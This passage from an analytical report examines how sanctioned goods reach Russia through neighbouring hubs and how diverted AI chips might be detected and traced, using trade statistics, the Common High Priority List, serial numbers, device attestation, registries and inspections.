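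This objection largely doesn't apply to goods that never arrive, because they can't meet local demand. Goods missing from the import records might have arrived undeclared, as in Fisman and Wei's study of tax evasion. But Kyrgyz importers had the same reason to evade tax in 2021, when the export and import figures roughly matched.

For goods that do arrive, researchers can compare trade in banned goods with trade in similar goods that are not banned. Suppose that in the invented example the exporter's sales of the banned machine to the hub quadrupled, while its sales there of similar goods not covered by the ban rose by half. General growth in the hub's demand would explain a rise of half, leaving a factor of 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7. If sales of the banned machine to the rest of the world also grew 10 per cent faster than sales of the other goods, the factor falls to about 2.4. Chupilkin and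 colleagues use this method, called a triple difference, which compares two types of goods, two groups of countries, and the periods before and after sanctions.

With this method, they found that European exports of sanctioned goods to Russia's three neighbours rose by an extra 27 to 54 per cent, depending on the type of goods. The result for dual-use goods is less certain than it appears, because in an alternative estimate that gives large trade flows more weight, the extra increase was only about 5 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the comparison goods were also being rerouted, so the method probably understates the total.

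The three countries' own exports are harder to explain by local demand. Their exports of dual-use goods to Russia rose to about 3.4 times what the trend in unsanctioned goods would suggest, and the alternative estimate is nearly the same. Payment methods also suggest transshipment. Banks that issue letters of credit, which guarantee payment to an exporter, have to check their customers. European exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 55 per cent for products that seldom use such letters and by an extra 21 per cent for those that often do. Ordinary buyers in these countries would have had much less reason to avoid the banks.

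Unit values (a shipment's value divided by its quantity) can show whether middlemen are charging to reroute goods. The unit values of the three countries' exports to Russia roughly doubled relative to their exports elsewhere, while those of European exports to the three countries rose by only about 3 per cent. But a product code may cover both cheap and expensive models, so the average can double because buyers switched to more expensive ones. Unit values can also fall when a ban depends on price. The EU banned many luxury items only if they cost more than about 300 euros, and the average price of luxury goods sold to Russia fell by about a quarter relative to goods not under sanctions. Exporters may have complied by selling cheaper items, or some may have understated the price on the invoice.

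Shipment-level records give more direct evidence on the demand question, because they show goods entering the sanctioned country. *Decision to leave* uses Russian customs records, which cover about 12 million imports in 2022 alone and list the product, value, seller, recipient and any trademark. This let the researchers follow a brand as its sellers changed. One American electronics brand had reached Russia almost entirely through a trading company in Ireland. After March 2022 those sales nearly disappeared, and traders in places including Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey took over. By 2023 such traders had replaced about a fifth of the lost direct sales of industrial and dual-use goods under Western brands. Nearly a quarter of all imports of Western brands involved a combination of product, brand and exporting country that had not appeared before the sanctions.

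The trademark also makes the price comparison more convincing. Unit values rose almost 20 per cent more for Western brands than for other brands of the same product in the same month, so a general rise in the product's price can't explain the difference.

Records from the hub can show which companies are responsible. *To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used bills of lading, the documents that carriers issue for cargo, from several neutral countries. Domestic companies there increased their exports of sanctioned products to Russia, while companies with headquarters in sanctioning countries cut theirs. In national totals, the two changes would have partly cancelled out.

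The Russian customs records don't meaningfully cover trade inside the customs union, so they are of little use for goods that reached Russia from Armenia, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan. For those goods, researchers still have to rely mainly on the national totals and the gaps between them.

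## The Common High Priority List and a possible list for AI hardware

Before investigators can compare trade statistics, they must choose which of several thousand HS codes to examine. For Russia's weapons, Western governments chose the codes largely by studying what Ukraine found in the wreckage. The United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom now share the Common High Priority List, a list of 50 six-digit codes covering goods that Russia needs for its weapons and that traders are likely to divert there.

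### From recovered part to listed code

Suppose investigators find an amplifier chip in a cruise missile. Its markings give the maker and model, and the maker's data sheet describes its function. Its customs code is 8542.33, which covers integrated-circuit amplifiers, including those in hearing aids and car radios. The four governments then rank the code. *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), from BIS, the American export-control bureau, gives the reasons for each tier.

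| Tier | Codes | Goods | Reason for the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits | Critical to precision-guided weapons; Russia doesn't produce them and few others do |
| 2 | 5 | Communications and navigation equipment, capacitors | Russia may make some but prefers Western ones |
| 3.A | 16 | Other electronics, such as transistors and computer processing units | Used in weapons, but more suppliers exist |
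| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, optics, aircraft parts | Used in weapons |
| 4.A | 11 | Mainly equipment for making and testing electronics | Needed to produce the parts above |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Needed to manufacture weapons |

The governments inferred most of tier 4 from the recovered parts, because the machines needed to make those parts, such as lathes, are not found in crashed missiles.

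The list began with nine codes, now tiers 1 and 2, for which BIS issued guidance in May 2023. According to BIS, it had 38 codes by July, and BIS later added seven more, including some for bearings. The latest substantive change was in February 2024, when five codes for machine tools brought the total to 50. The last entry in the revision log of the UK government's *Common High Priority Items list* (2023), from August 2024, records translations into Armenian, Georgian, Kazakh, Uzbek and Mandarin.

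The Common High Priority List is meant to show companies and customs officers which goods to check most closely. Listing an item doesn't itself make exporting it illegal; each government's export-control law does that, and it covers far more goods. The US Bureau of Industry and Security asks exporters selling goods under the top nine codes to collect specified information from the customer before the sale, for which they can use a sample certification form, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*. In October 2024 the bureau also recommended that banks do extra checks on suspicious export transactions, according to BakerHostetler (2025). Banks are badly placed to do this. Experts told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that a bank sees the payment and not the item.

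CAR has checked the list against parts from a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile, Shahed 136-type drones and a North Korean missile. Hayes reports that fewer than 10 per cent of the parts fell outside the list, and that about 40 per cent of those in the Kh-69 were in tier 1. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any chip would match one of the four tier 1 codes, which cover processors, memories, amplifiers and "other" integrated circuits.

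### Trade in the listed goods

GAO added up what 51 countries and Hong Kong reported exporting to Russia under the 50 codes. Adjusted for inflation, the total fell from $12.2 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022, then rose to $8.2 billion in 2023. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly study from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, finds that Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period and have not returned to their pre-war level.

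Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so both studies rely on sellers' reports, which probably overstate the fall. KSE Institute (2024) put Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, more than GAO's total for the whole year and only 10 per cent below the pre-sanctions level.

Higher prices have the opposite effect on the figures, because they can make exports appear to grow even when the quantity shipped falls. Fortune (2025) reports a Bank of Finland study in which the median price of sanctioned Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024. China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 per cent in value but fell by 13 per cent in quantity, so the average price roughly doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87).

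Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that by 2025 Russia was paying about four times as much for listed Chinese goods as China's other customers. Across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 per cent above the world price for most of the war, partly because sellers outside China charged close to the world price, or less, in the two most valuable tiers. Russia already paid a premium for Chinese goods in 2021, so some of the later premium may reflect better or more specialised goods.

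China's share of the recorded supply rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to 75–85 per cent. Under some codes, Chinese goods seem to have replaced Western ones. For example, China supplied about half of Russia's static converters in 2021 and 95 per cent in 2025. For processors (8542.31) and miscellaneous integrated circuits (8542.39), Hong Kong took over from the Western exporters, which suggests that many of the chips are still Western but reach Russia by a longer route. The US State Department estimated that Chinese intermediaries supplied Russia with more than $2.3 billion of listed goods from American and allied producers between the invasion and January 2024.

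Russia has also turned to its own parts. In the Kh-69 that CAR examined, Russian companies made 29 per cent of the components dated 2021 but 90 per cent of those dated 2023. These figures probably overstate the shift, because Russia assembled the missile between April and June 2024, and recent foreign parts would have taken longer to arrive than domestic ones.

### The list and the wider sanctions

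Most of the fall in trade happened in 2022, so the list, which dates from 2023, can't have caused it. The export bans and many companies' decisions to leave Russia came before the list.

The list may have influenced later exports. GAO found that exports in tiers 1 and 2 fell again in 2023 while those in tiers 3 and 4 rose, as one would expect if exporters and customs officers concentrated on the top tiers. But the governments put goods in tier 1 partly because few countries make them, so Russia would have had more trouble replacing them even without the list.

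India's exports of tier 3.A goods to Russia were between about $1 million and $10 million in a typical month of 2023, but reached $137 million in August 2024. In July, the US deputy Treasury secretary had reportedly warned Indian banks that they risked sanctions for handling such trade, and by September exports had fallen to $7 million. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in the first edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, attribute the fall mainly to this threat. The goods were on the list the whole time, so listing them didn't prevent the surge, but it may have helped the banks identify which customers to drop.

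Prices don't separate the two effects either. *From sanctions to price surges*, a Bank of Finland paper, finds that sanctioned goods became more expensive for Russia even when they came from countries that hadn't imposed sanctions. The prices of unsanctioned goods from some of those countries rose too.

Researchers could get closer by studying the 12 codes that joined the list after July 2023, comparing trade in each code before and after it was added with trade in similar codes that were never listed. The five machine-tool codes don't look promising, because they belong to the only tier in which Russia imports more than it did before the controls. Even this test would be messy, because governments kept changing the other rules. In June 2024, for example, BIS extended its Russian licence requirement to another 522 codes.

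### The codes for AI hardware

The HS code for an accelerator changes as manufacturers build the accelerator into larger products. US customs rulings, which importers request for specific products, show which codes apply.

| Code | AI hardware | What else it covers | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Unmounted accelerator chips | Processors and controllers of every kind | Tier 1 |
| 8473.30 | Accelerator boards and cards | Other computer parts and accessories | No |
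| 8471.50 | AI servers, trays and racks | Ordinary servers and some motherboards | Tier 3.A |
| 8471.80 | Possibly some graphics cards | Computer units not used for processing, storage, input or output | Tier 4.A |

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) puts Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 graphics processors, under tariff code 8471.50. The agency chose 8473.30 for an AI accelerator in *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* and for an external graphics processor in *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025). The case for 8471.80 is weaker because it comes from Wove, a commercial tariff site that classifies graphics cards under that code but gives 8473.30 as an alternative.

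The Russia list therefore treats the same processor inconsistently. A bare accelerator is in the top tier, a board carrying it isn't on the list, and a server full of such boards is in tier 3.A. This matters little for Russia, because the legal bans don't depend on the tier. Leaving out the boards would be a serious gap in a list designed for AI hardware, since a smuggler could take them out of a server and ship them under the unlisted code.

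Small differences between products can also change the code. The customs agency put one board under 8471.50 in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2019) and another under 8473.30 in *The tariff classification and country of origin of a motherboard from Taiwan* (2021), perhaps because only one of them had a processor fitted. Two honest exporters could easily classify such a product differently, and their countries' figures would then show a mirror gap even if no goods had been diverted.

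Legitimate assembly can look like transshipment too. The GB300 racks in the 2026 ruling start as trays from Taiwan. A factory in Mexico installs 18 trays in each rack, adds cooling, power and networking, and sends the finished rack to the United States. Because the trays enter Mexico under the same code the rack leaves under, 8471.50, a new factory of this kind would make Mexico's imports and exports under that code jump together, as in a transshipment hub.

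### False alarms, model numbers and thresholds

As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 consignments a year reach a hub under code 8471.50, that 500 of them contain restricted AI servers, and that smugglers will divert 10 of those 500. Officials who check every consignment under the code will find one diversion per 1,000 checks. If the declaration includes the model number, they can check only the restricted servers and find one per 50 checks.

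Suppose they also use a warning sign, such as a buyer with no trading history, that applies to 80 per cent of the diverted consignments and 10 per cent of the rest. Among the 500 AI consignments, it flags 57, of which 8 are diversions, or one in seven. Across the whole code, it flags 1,007, and only one in 126 is a diversion, because the code covers so many ordinary computers.

Longer national codes are of limited help. The American tariff has a ten-digit line for graphics processors, but Wove's *Graphics processing units (GPUs)* gives a gaming product, the GeForce RTX 4090, as an example of what that line covers. A product's stated purpose can be just as vague. In a second ruling titled *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China*, U.S. Customs and Border Protection describes a board for gaming, graphics and artificial intelligence.

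A list for AI hardware could use a performance threshold, as American export rules already do to define restricted chips. A new chip above the threshold would then be covered from its first day on sale. But customs officers can't see a chip's total processing performance on its box, so someone would have to publish the model numbers of chips that exceed the threshold. For servers, officers would also need to know the number of accelerators inside, because the same chassis may hold four or eight.

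The United States already uses a customs category narrower than an HS code. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced computing chips and products containing them from 15 January 2026. It exempts imports for several uses, including American data centres, repairs and research. Importers may therefore have to declare a second code to show whether the tariff or an exemption applies. If exporting countries and hubs adopted a common supplementary code for restricted accelerators, investigators could compare trade in those products alone. The American code covers only imports into the United States, so investigators can't currently use it to track what leaves Taiwan for Malaysia.

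### What would justify an entry

Finding a part in a missile is a very good reason to list the part's customs code, because it proves that the weapon's maker wanted the part and managed to get it. But this evidence comes late, after the missile has been fired.

Seizures are the closest equivalent for AI hardware. A seized server shows that a smuggler thought it worth the risk, but customs officers mostly find what they are already looking for, so a list based on seizures would tend to repeat their existing priorities. Procurement records that name a chip show that a buyer wanted it, but not that it arrived. Computing performance shows what a buyer could do with the hardware, which is the reason for controlling it. Governments know a chip's performance before the first sale, although it is not evidence of demand or diversion.

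It would therefore make sense to choose products for the list by performance and to assign their tiers using seizures and procurement records. The Russia list's other criteria apply quite well to AI hardware. An accelerator with few makers and no equivalent from the buyer's own industry should rank near the top, then move down if that industry catches up.

### Updating the list, and its cost

The UK government calls the list "living", but its 50 codes have not changed since February 2024. This does little harm when the entries are as broad as "memories". A list of accelerator models would be out of date within a year, and the Harmonized System also changes too slowly, since countries usually revise it every five years or so. Chip designers are best placed to supply the information for updates, because they know each product's specifications before it ships. A government would have to check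 their figures, since a designer gains sales if its product falls just below the threshold.

Agreement would be harder to reach than it was over Russia. All four governments had already banned the listed exports, whereas the licence requirement for AI chips is a US rule. Singapore has said that it won't enforce other countries' export controls. A useful list would need the agreement of at least Taiwan, where much of the hardware originates, and the main hubs.

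The cost to lawful trade depends mostly on how narrow the entries are. At an assumed $200 per check, the hub in the example would spend $2 million a year checking everything under 8471.50 and $100,000 checking only the restricted servers. Delays might cost buyers more than the checks. Before the war, Russia bought a nearly negligible share of the Western coalition's exports of the listed goods, so cutting it off disrupted little other trade. China buys so much under the same codes that Risinger and colleagues could not separate re-exports to Russia from ordinary business. A list of broad codes aimed at China would burden a large part of the world's electronics trade.

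## Identifiers on AI accelerators and servers

The markings on a server can often identify it, while the customs code on its shipment can't. Few of the foreign parts in North Korea's Unha-3 rocket had a readable serial number, but an AI server has one on most of its major components, along with several electronic identifiers. Each maker has its own numbering, and Nvidia's matters most because its accelerators dominate the market.

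### From the chip to the carton

The innermost marks are on the package, the housing around the silicon. They are visible only once the heat sink is removed. Chip makers usually put a model code, a date code and a lot code there, so the marks identify a batch. NVIDIA's (2023) guide to locating serial numbers starts with the circuit board and doesn't explain the package marks, so an outsider would probably need the company's help to interpret them.

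The serial number identifies a single board. On cards such as the H100, it is on a sticker on the rear plate, with a bar code. According to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, a program that reports on the accelerators in a running computer, the serial number it reports matches the one printed on the board. Two accelerators on the same board may share a serial number.

Each board also has a small permanent memory, the InfoROM, which holds configuration data and a running total of the time the accelerator's driver has been in use. Investigators could use this total to work out the latest date the board could have been delivered. A board with 8,000 hours on it has been in use for at least eleven months, so its user must have received it at least that long before the total was read. A date code gives the earliest possible delivery date, so the two together could narrow the delivery to a few months,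 if nobody has tampered with either.

The driver, the software that lets a computer use the accelerator, also reports a UUID, which is unique to each accelerator but doesn't appear on any label. If one investigator has a UUID from a cloud company's logs and another has a photograph of a board's label, they can't tell whether they have found the same accelerator unless Nvidia, or someone who has run the machine, can match the two numbers. For gaming cards, the UUID may be the only number available in software. A user in the developer forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers* looked through output that people had posted online and found none from a GeForce card that included a serial number.

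An AI server's network cards also have identifiers. NVIDIA's *Finding the GUID/MAC and Serial Number on the Adapter Card* describes labels that show a serial number and a network address. The address is called a MAC address on Ethernet and a GUID on InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters. Neighbouring equipment often logs these addresses, so a data centre may still have a record of them after the server has left. Some labels also name a country of manufacture, but NVIDIA warns that it may make the same product in other countries.

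Many servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators inspect the machine remotely, even when its operating system isn't running. On Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers, an administrator can log in to the controller and see the serial number of each installed accelerator. Newer controllers can also supply the data through Redfish, a standard interface. Nvidia's sample Redfish output includes part numbers, serial numbers and production dates. Some servers have no management controller, and some controllers can't list accelerators.

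The chassis has its own serial number. On one Nvidia network switch, it is on a tab that pulls out from the rear panel, according to NVIDIA's *Inventory Pull-out Tab*. On some systems the driver also reports the serial number of the chassis that holds an accelerator, so a single saved file of its output can link the accelerator to its chassis. Cartons, if the smuggler has not thrown them away, usually repeat some of these numbers, and a shipping label may name the recipient, as one did for the drone parts seized in Jawf.

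| Identifier | What it identifies | How to read it | Must the machine be running? | Who could link it to a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package marks | Batch | By eye, with the heat sink off | No | Chip designer, but only to a list of possible buyers |
| Board part number | Model | Driver, management controller, often the label | Not for the label | Nobody, on its own |
| Board serial number | One board | Label, driver or management controller | Not for the label | Nvidia, server builder |
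| InfoROM data | One board's history | Driver | Yes | Nvidia or server builder, using the serial number |
| UUID | One accelerator | Driver | Yes | Nvidia, if it recorded the UUID with the serial number |
| Device certificate | One accelerator | Challenge and signed answer | Yes | Nvidia, if it recorded the certificate with the serial number |
| MAC address or GUID | One network card or port | Label, operating system, network logs | Not for the label or old logs | Card maker, server builder |
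| Management records | One server and its parts | Web page or Redfish | It needs power but no operating system | Server builder |
| Chassis serial number | One server | Label | No | Server builder, distributor, reseller |
| Carton label | One package or shipment | By eye | No | Seller, carrier |

Serial numbers may help investigators find servers that came from the same order, even before any company replies. In Nvidia's sample output from a server with three accelerators, two of the 13-digit serial numbers share their first nine digits. If Nvidia numbers its boards in runs, investigators could compare the numbers from several seizures, as CAR did with the Houthi drones. Nvidia's guide doesn't explain what the digits mean, so this is only a possibility.

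### Device certificates

A device certificate is much harder for a smuggler to fake than a printed label because it depends on a secret inside the chip. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how Nvidia's certificates work. Cloud customers normally use them to check that they are sending private data to a genuine accelerator.

1. **Manufacture.** Each accelerator has a secret key fused into its hardware, and Nvidia's certificate authority signs a certificate for the matching public key. The accelerator can sign messages with the secret key. Anyone who has the public key can check a signature but can't forge one.
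2. **Start-up.** The accelerator combines its secret with measurements of its own firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key. It uses the original key to sign a certificate for this new one. If someone changes the firmware, the attestation key changes too.
3. **Certificate check.** The person or program checking the device, called the verifier, collects a chain of five certificates that leads to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the computer's copy. It also asks an online service, which NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes as working in real time, whether any certificate has been revoked.
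4. **Challenge.** The verifier sends the accelerator a new random number.
5. **Signed answer.** The accelerator returns a report containing that number and 64 records of its firmware and configuration, signed with the attestation key. A recording of an earlier answer would have the wrong number.
6. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and compares the records with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

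If everything matches, the verifier knows that a genuine Nvidia accelerator with a particular identity has just responded and that its firmware is as expected. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the result, which include the model, a unique device identifier and the status of the certificates. No field records an owner, a licence or a location.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also points out that Nvidia's method does not show where the machine is. A front company in Malaysia could answer a remote check by forwarding the inspector's challenge over the internet to servers it had already sent to China, which would return valid signatures. Investigators would need other evidence of the servers' location, such as an inspection or one of the location-estimation methods that Tavenner discusses in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

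The method also needs a working machine and an operator willing to run the software. An investigator with a loose board would first have to install the board in a compatible server. A smuggler's customer can choose never to run the check, since an accelerator doesn't need it for ordinary computing. For the same reason, if Nvidia revoked a diverted accelerator's certificate, the accelerator would be useless for confidential cloud services but probably still usable for training a model.

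Certificates could in principle record something about ownership. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a network card, the ConnectX-8, with spare slots where customers can install their own certificates. A data centre could use a slot to mark a card as its property. But the certificate would be only as reliable as the company that installed it, and a front company would presumably be willing to install one.

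### From one label to a named buyer

Suppose an investigator has a single photograph of the serial number on an accelerator module, taken in a warehouse in China. The companies and figures in this example are invented.

Nvidia looks up the number and finds that it shipped the module to a server builder in an order of 4,096. The builder scanned every module during assembly, so it can identify which of the 512 eight-module servers this one went into. It sold that server and 63 others to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller scanned the chassis numbers as the machines left its warehouse, and it finds this server's number on an invoice to a data-centre company in Malaysia, with a delivery date and address. The investigator now has a named buyer and can ask to see the server.

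Nvidia searched its records for the module's number, while the reseller searched for the chassis number. Only the server builder had both. If it hadn't recorded which module went into which chassis, the investigator would have been left with 512 servers and a list of everyone who had bought one. If the builder had recorded this but the reseller hadn't scanned the chassis numbers, the investigator would have had 64 possible servers. The reseller might have sold those to eight or nine customers, still few enough to question.

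The builder's records can also go out of date. Data centres return faulty modules and receive replacements, so a module may have left its original server before anyone diverted it. The investigator should therefore also ask for repair and warranty records, to avoid accusing a company that had already returned the module to its supplier.

A photograph of the management controller's inventory page would be much more useful than one of a label. It might show eight module numbers, which should all trace to the same chassis in the builder's records. If they don't, someone may have rebuilt the machine. Investigators would still need reliable provenance for either kind of photograph.

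### Telling licensed chips from diverted ones

Until late 2025, investigators could treat the mere presence of an H200 in China as evidence of diversion. The H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, was subject to a presumption of denial for exports to China. President Trump cleared it for sale there in December 2025. A rule published the next month replaced the presumption with case-by-case review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

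The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Applicants had asked for 3.4 million. The approvals covered the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

Few of these chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce official told Congress in July 2026 that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping H200s to China. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that the orders it lists, including those for Alibaba and Tencent, were still marked "not shipped" in the official data.

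The number of licensed sales affects how strongly an H200's presence in China suggests diversion. Suppose smugglers have brought in 50,000 H200s. If licensed sellers have delivered only 5,000, about 91 per cent of the H200s there are diverted. If they have delivered 450,000, the share is 10 per cent. For now the true share is probably closer to 91 per cent, so a chip's model is still useful evidence of diversion. But it can't settle the case of a particular company that says it has a licence.

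Approvals for chips that were never delivered may also provide cover for smuggling. A company with permission to buy 75,000 H200s has a genuine licence to show an inspector, even if Nvidia never sent it any. It could fill its data centre with smuggled H200s, and an inspector who compared the number of chips with the number on the licence would find nothing wrong.

A list of the serial numbers shipped under each licence would solve this. If a chip's number isn't on the list, the chip reached China some other way. If the number is on the list but a company other than the approved buyer has the chip, the export was legal and the problem is a later transfer. Investigators would need to check corporate ownership before drawing that conclusion, because some approvals name a subsidiary. One of AMD's approvals for Tencent, for example, names Orient Power Holdings.

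The testing laboratory could compile such a list. Under the January rule, applicants must show that independent testers in the United States have verified the product's performance and security, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). These testers could record every serial number if they handle every chip, but if they only test samples, the exporter would have to make the list when it packs the shipment.

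Serial numbers matter less for some other models. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that American rules allow into China, so a B200 found there is still strong evidence of diversion. The production date may help with the older A100. A chip made in 2021 could have arrived legally before the October 2022 controls, but one made in 2024 must have arrived after them.

### Who could keep a registry

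A registry would save investigators from asking each seller in turn. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, proposed that BIS keep a record of who currently owns each controlled chip outside the United States. Exporters would have to report their sales of high-performance chips and of computers containing them. Grunewald and Aird thought BIS could use the record to choose chips for random inspection and notice where large numbers were accumulating. They also expected it to make the rules more predictable for exporters.

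A registry could help officials detect two kinds of large-scale smuggling. In the first, smugglers set up many shell companies that place small orders with distributors. A registry would list those orders together, so officials might notice that a dozen buyers share an address or a director. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy in bulk and send most of the chips to China. The registry would correctly name the cloud company as the buyer, but it would still list the chips there after they had left. Inspectors would have to visit and check for the serial numbers in the registry. This is more reliable than counting chips, because a company that knows an inspection is coming can borrow servers from someone else to make up the count.

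Congress may soon require chip security measures that depend on such a list. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The bill had not yet passed. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes a March version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. "Periodic on-site audits or inventories" would count as one. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that companies can prepare for inspections unless they are random or at short notice. That seems right, although checking serial numbers would limit how much preparation could help.

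BIS is the obvious body to hold a registry because it issues the licences and can penalise exporters that don't report. It could begin by adding serial numbers to the monthly reports that the November 2026 rule requires. National Law Review notes that BIS also expects exporters to keep the records they obtain of data centres' customer checks, but BIS would have to request these from each company separately.

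Nvidia could start a registry sooner, since it already assigns the serial numbers and issues the certificates. But it often doesn't know who bought the finished server, and it loses sales if it scrutinizes its customers too closely. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Elizabeth Warren accused its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of lying about what he knew of diversion to China. A registry that only Nvidia could inspect would not settle such a dispute, and it would leave out AMD's chips.

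Countries along the route could keep their own registries. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules for data centres will cover imported chips and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and might grow into a registry. A national registry would cover chips from every maker, and local officials could inspect the chips. But officials would lose track of chips that left the country unless the next country kept a registry too.

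Resale is a problem for every version, because owners have little reason to report selling a server and smugglers have a reason not to. A registry could deal with this by holding the last registered owner responsible for the server until someone registers a new one, as many countries do with cars.

Customers have good reasons to object to a complete registry. It would show how much computing power each company owns, where it is and how fast it is growing, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would want to know. A promise of confidentiality might not last. The figures for Alibaba and Tencent are public because the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his legal authority to release licensing information that the government normally keeps confidential.

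The registry could reveal less by accepting only narrow queries. An investigator could submit a serial number to learn whether the chip had a licence for China, but would need to make a formal request for the owner's name. The operator would still hold the full list. Replacing each serial number with a hash, a scrambled value that nobody can directly reverse, would not protect the list if it leaked, because a computer that tried 10 billion numbers a second could get through all 10 trillion possible 13-digit serial numbers in about 17 minutes. Mixing a secret key into each hash would prevent this, but customers would then have to trust whoever held the key.

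## Finding diverted AI chips without a battlefield

To trace a component by its serial number, investigators first have to read the number. When a missile lands in Ukraine, investigators there can examine its parts. A smuggled AI chip, however, goes to a guarded building in China, and its owner has every reason to keep strangers out. Investigators have to intercept the chip on the way or persuade someone to show it to them. Otherwise, they have to work from contracts and network signals.

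### Ways to reach the hardware

Customs seizures are the closest equivalent to recovering weapons from a battlefield. Officers who stop a crate of servers have the machines, usually with labels, and the shipping documents name a consignee. But the goods haven't yet reached their user, and the consignee may be a freight forwarder or a shell company. A seizure is therefore good evidence of a smuggling route but weaker evidence of who wanted the chips. Officers also catch badly disguised shipments more easily, so a government that relied only on seizures would probably think smugglers were clumsier than they are.

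In an end-use check, officials or the seller visit the declared address to see whether the goods are there. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers such visits effective but too expensive for routine use, and recommends saving them for high-risk exports. An inspector can instead direct a video tour of the building. This costs less but is easier to stage, and a dishonest company could use AI to generate the footage. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology for this work. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it in 2027, which Avellar doesn't expect to be enough.

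Inspectors can detect missing servers by checking a random sample. Suppose a data centre declared 4,000 servers and has secretly sold 200 of them. An inspector picks 50 serial numbers at random from the seller's records and asks to see those servers. The chance that all 50 are still there is about 0.95 to the power of 50, or 8 per cent, so the inspector has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the data centre sold only 40 servers, the chance of detection falls to about 40 per cent. The inspector has to choose the numbers on the day of the inspection and be able to tell whether a label belongs to the machine it is on.

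An end-use check can show that servers have left their declared address, but not where they went. It also covers only buyers who appear in the exporter's records, in countries that let inspectors in.

A test purchase can show that restricted chips have arrived. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a New York Times report that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold H100s. A buyer there can inspect the unit and trace the seller, but the unit may be counterfeit and the money goes to a smuggler. Market stalls also don't represent the whole trade. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, told Transformer that consignments range from a handful of accelerators to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. Someone buying 10,000 doesn't need a market stall, although AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions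 a market trader in Shenzhen who was arranging a shipment worth over $100 million.

The owner of a smuggled accelerator can't easily return it to Nvidia when it fails, so repair shops see chips from owners who would never talk to an investigator. Repair volumes could also give a rough estimate of how many restricted chips are in use. If shops in one city repaired 100 a month, and 5 per cent of accelerators needed such a repair each year (both figures are invented), about 24,000 would be in use nearby. At a failure rate of 10 per cent the estimate would be 12,000, so its accuracy depends on knowing the failure rate. Repair shops also see older and heavily used models more often than new ones, so evidence of newer models arrives late. The same is true of the second-hand market, since owners sell chips when they no longer want them.

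An insider can explain what no label shows, such as who ordered the chips and whether the managers knew the rules. But most employees see only part of a deal, and some have a grudge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* recommends another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers a share of the fines. Rewards would bring in more tips, including false ones, so investigators would still need a serial number or a document to confirm a tip. Rewards would probably work better on a reseller's staff in Singapore than on engineers in China, who would face much greater personal risk.

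Photographs are the cheapest substitute. If Nvidia recognises the serial number in a picture, the photographer has seen a real label or a copy of one. The picture doesn't show when or where it was taken, and sellers can reuse other people's pictures to attract customers. A prospective buyer can ask for a new picture with a handwritten date beside the label, which at least rules out an old image.

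### TSMC silicon in a Huawei processor

A laboratory teardown can expose a diversion that doesn't show on the outside of the product. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart for clients, found silicon made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor, and the finding became public in October 2024. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when American restrictions took effect.

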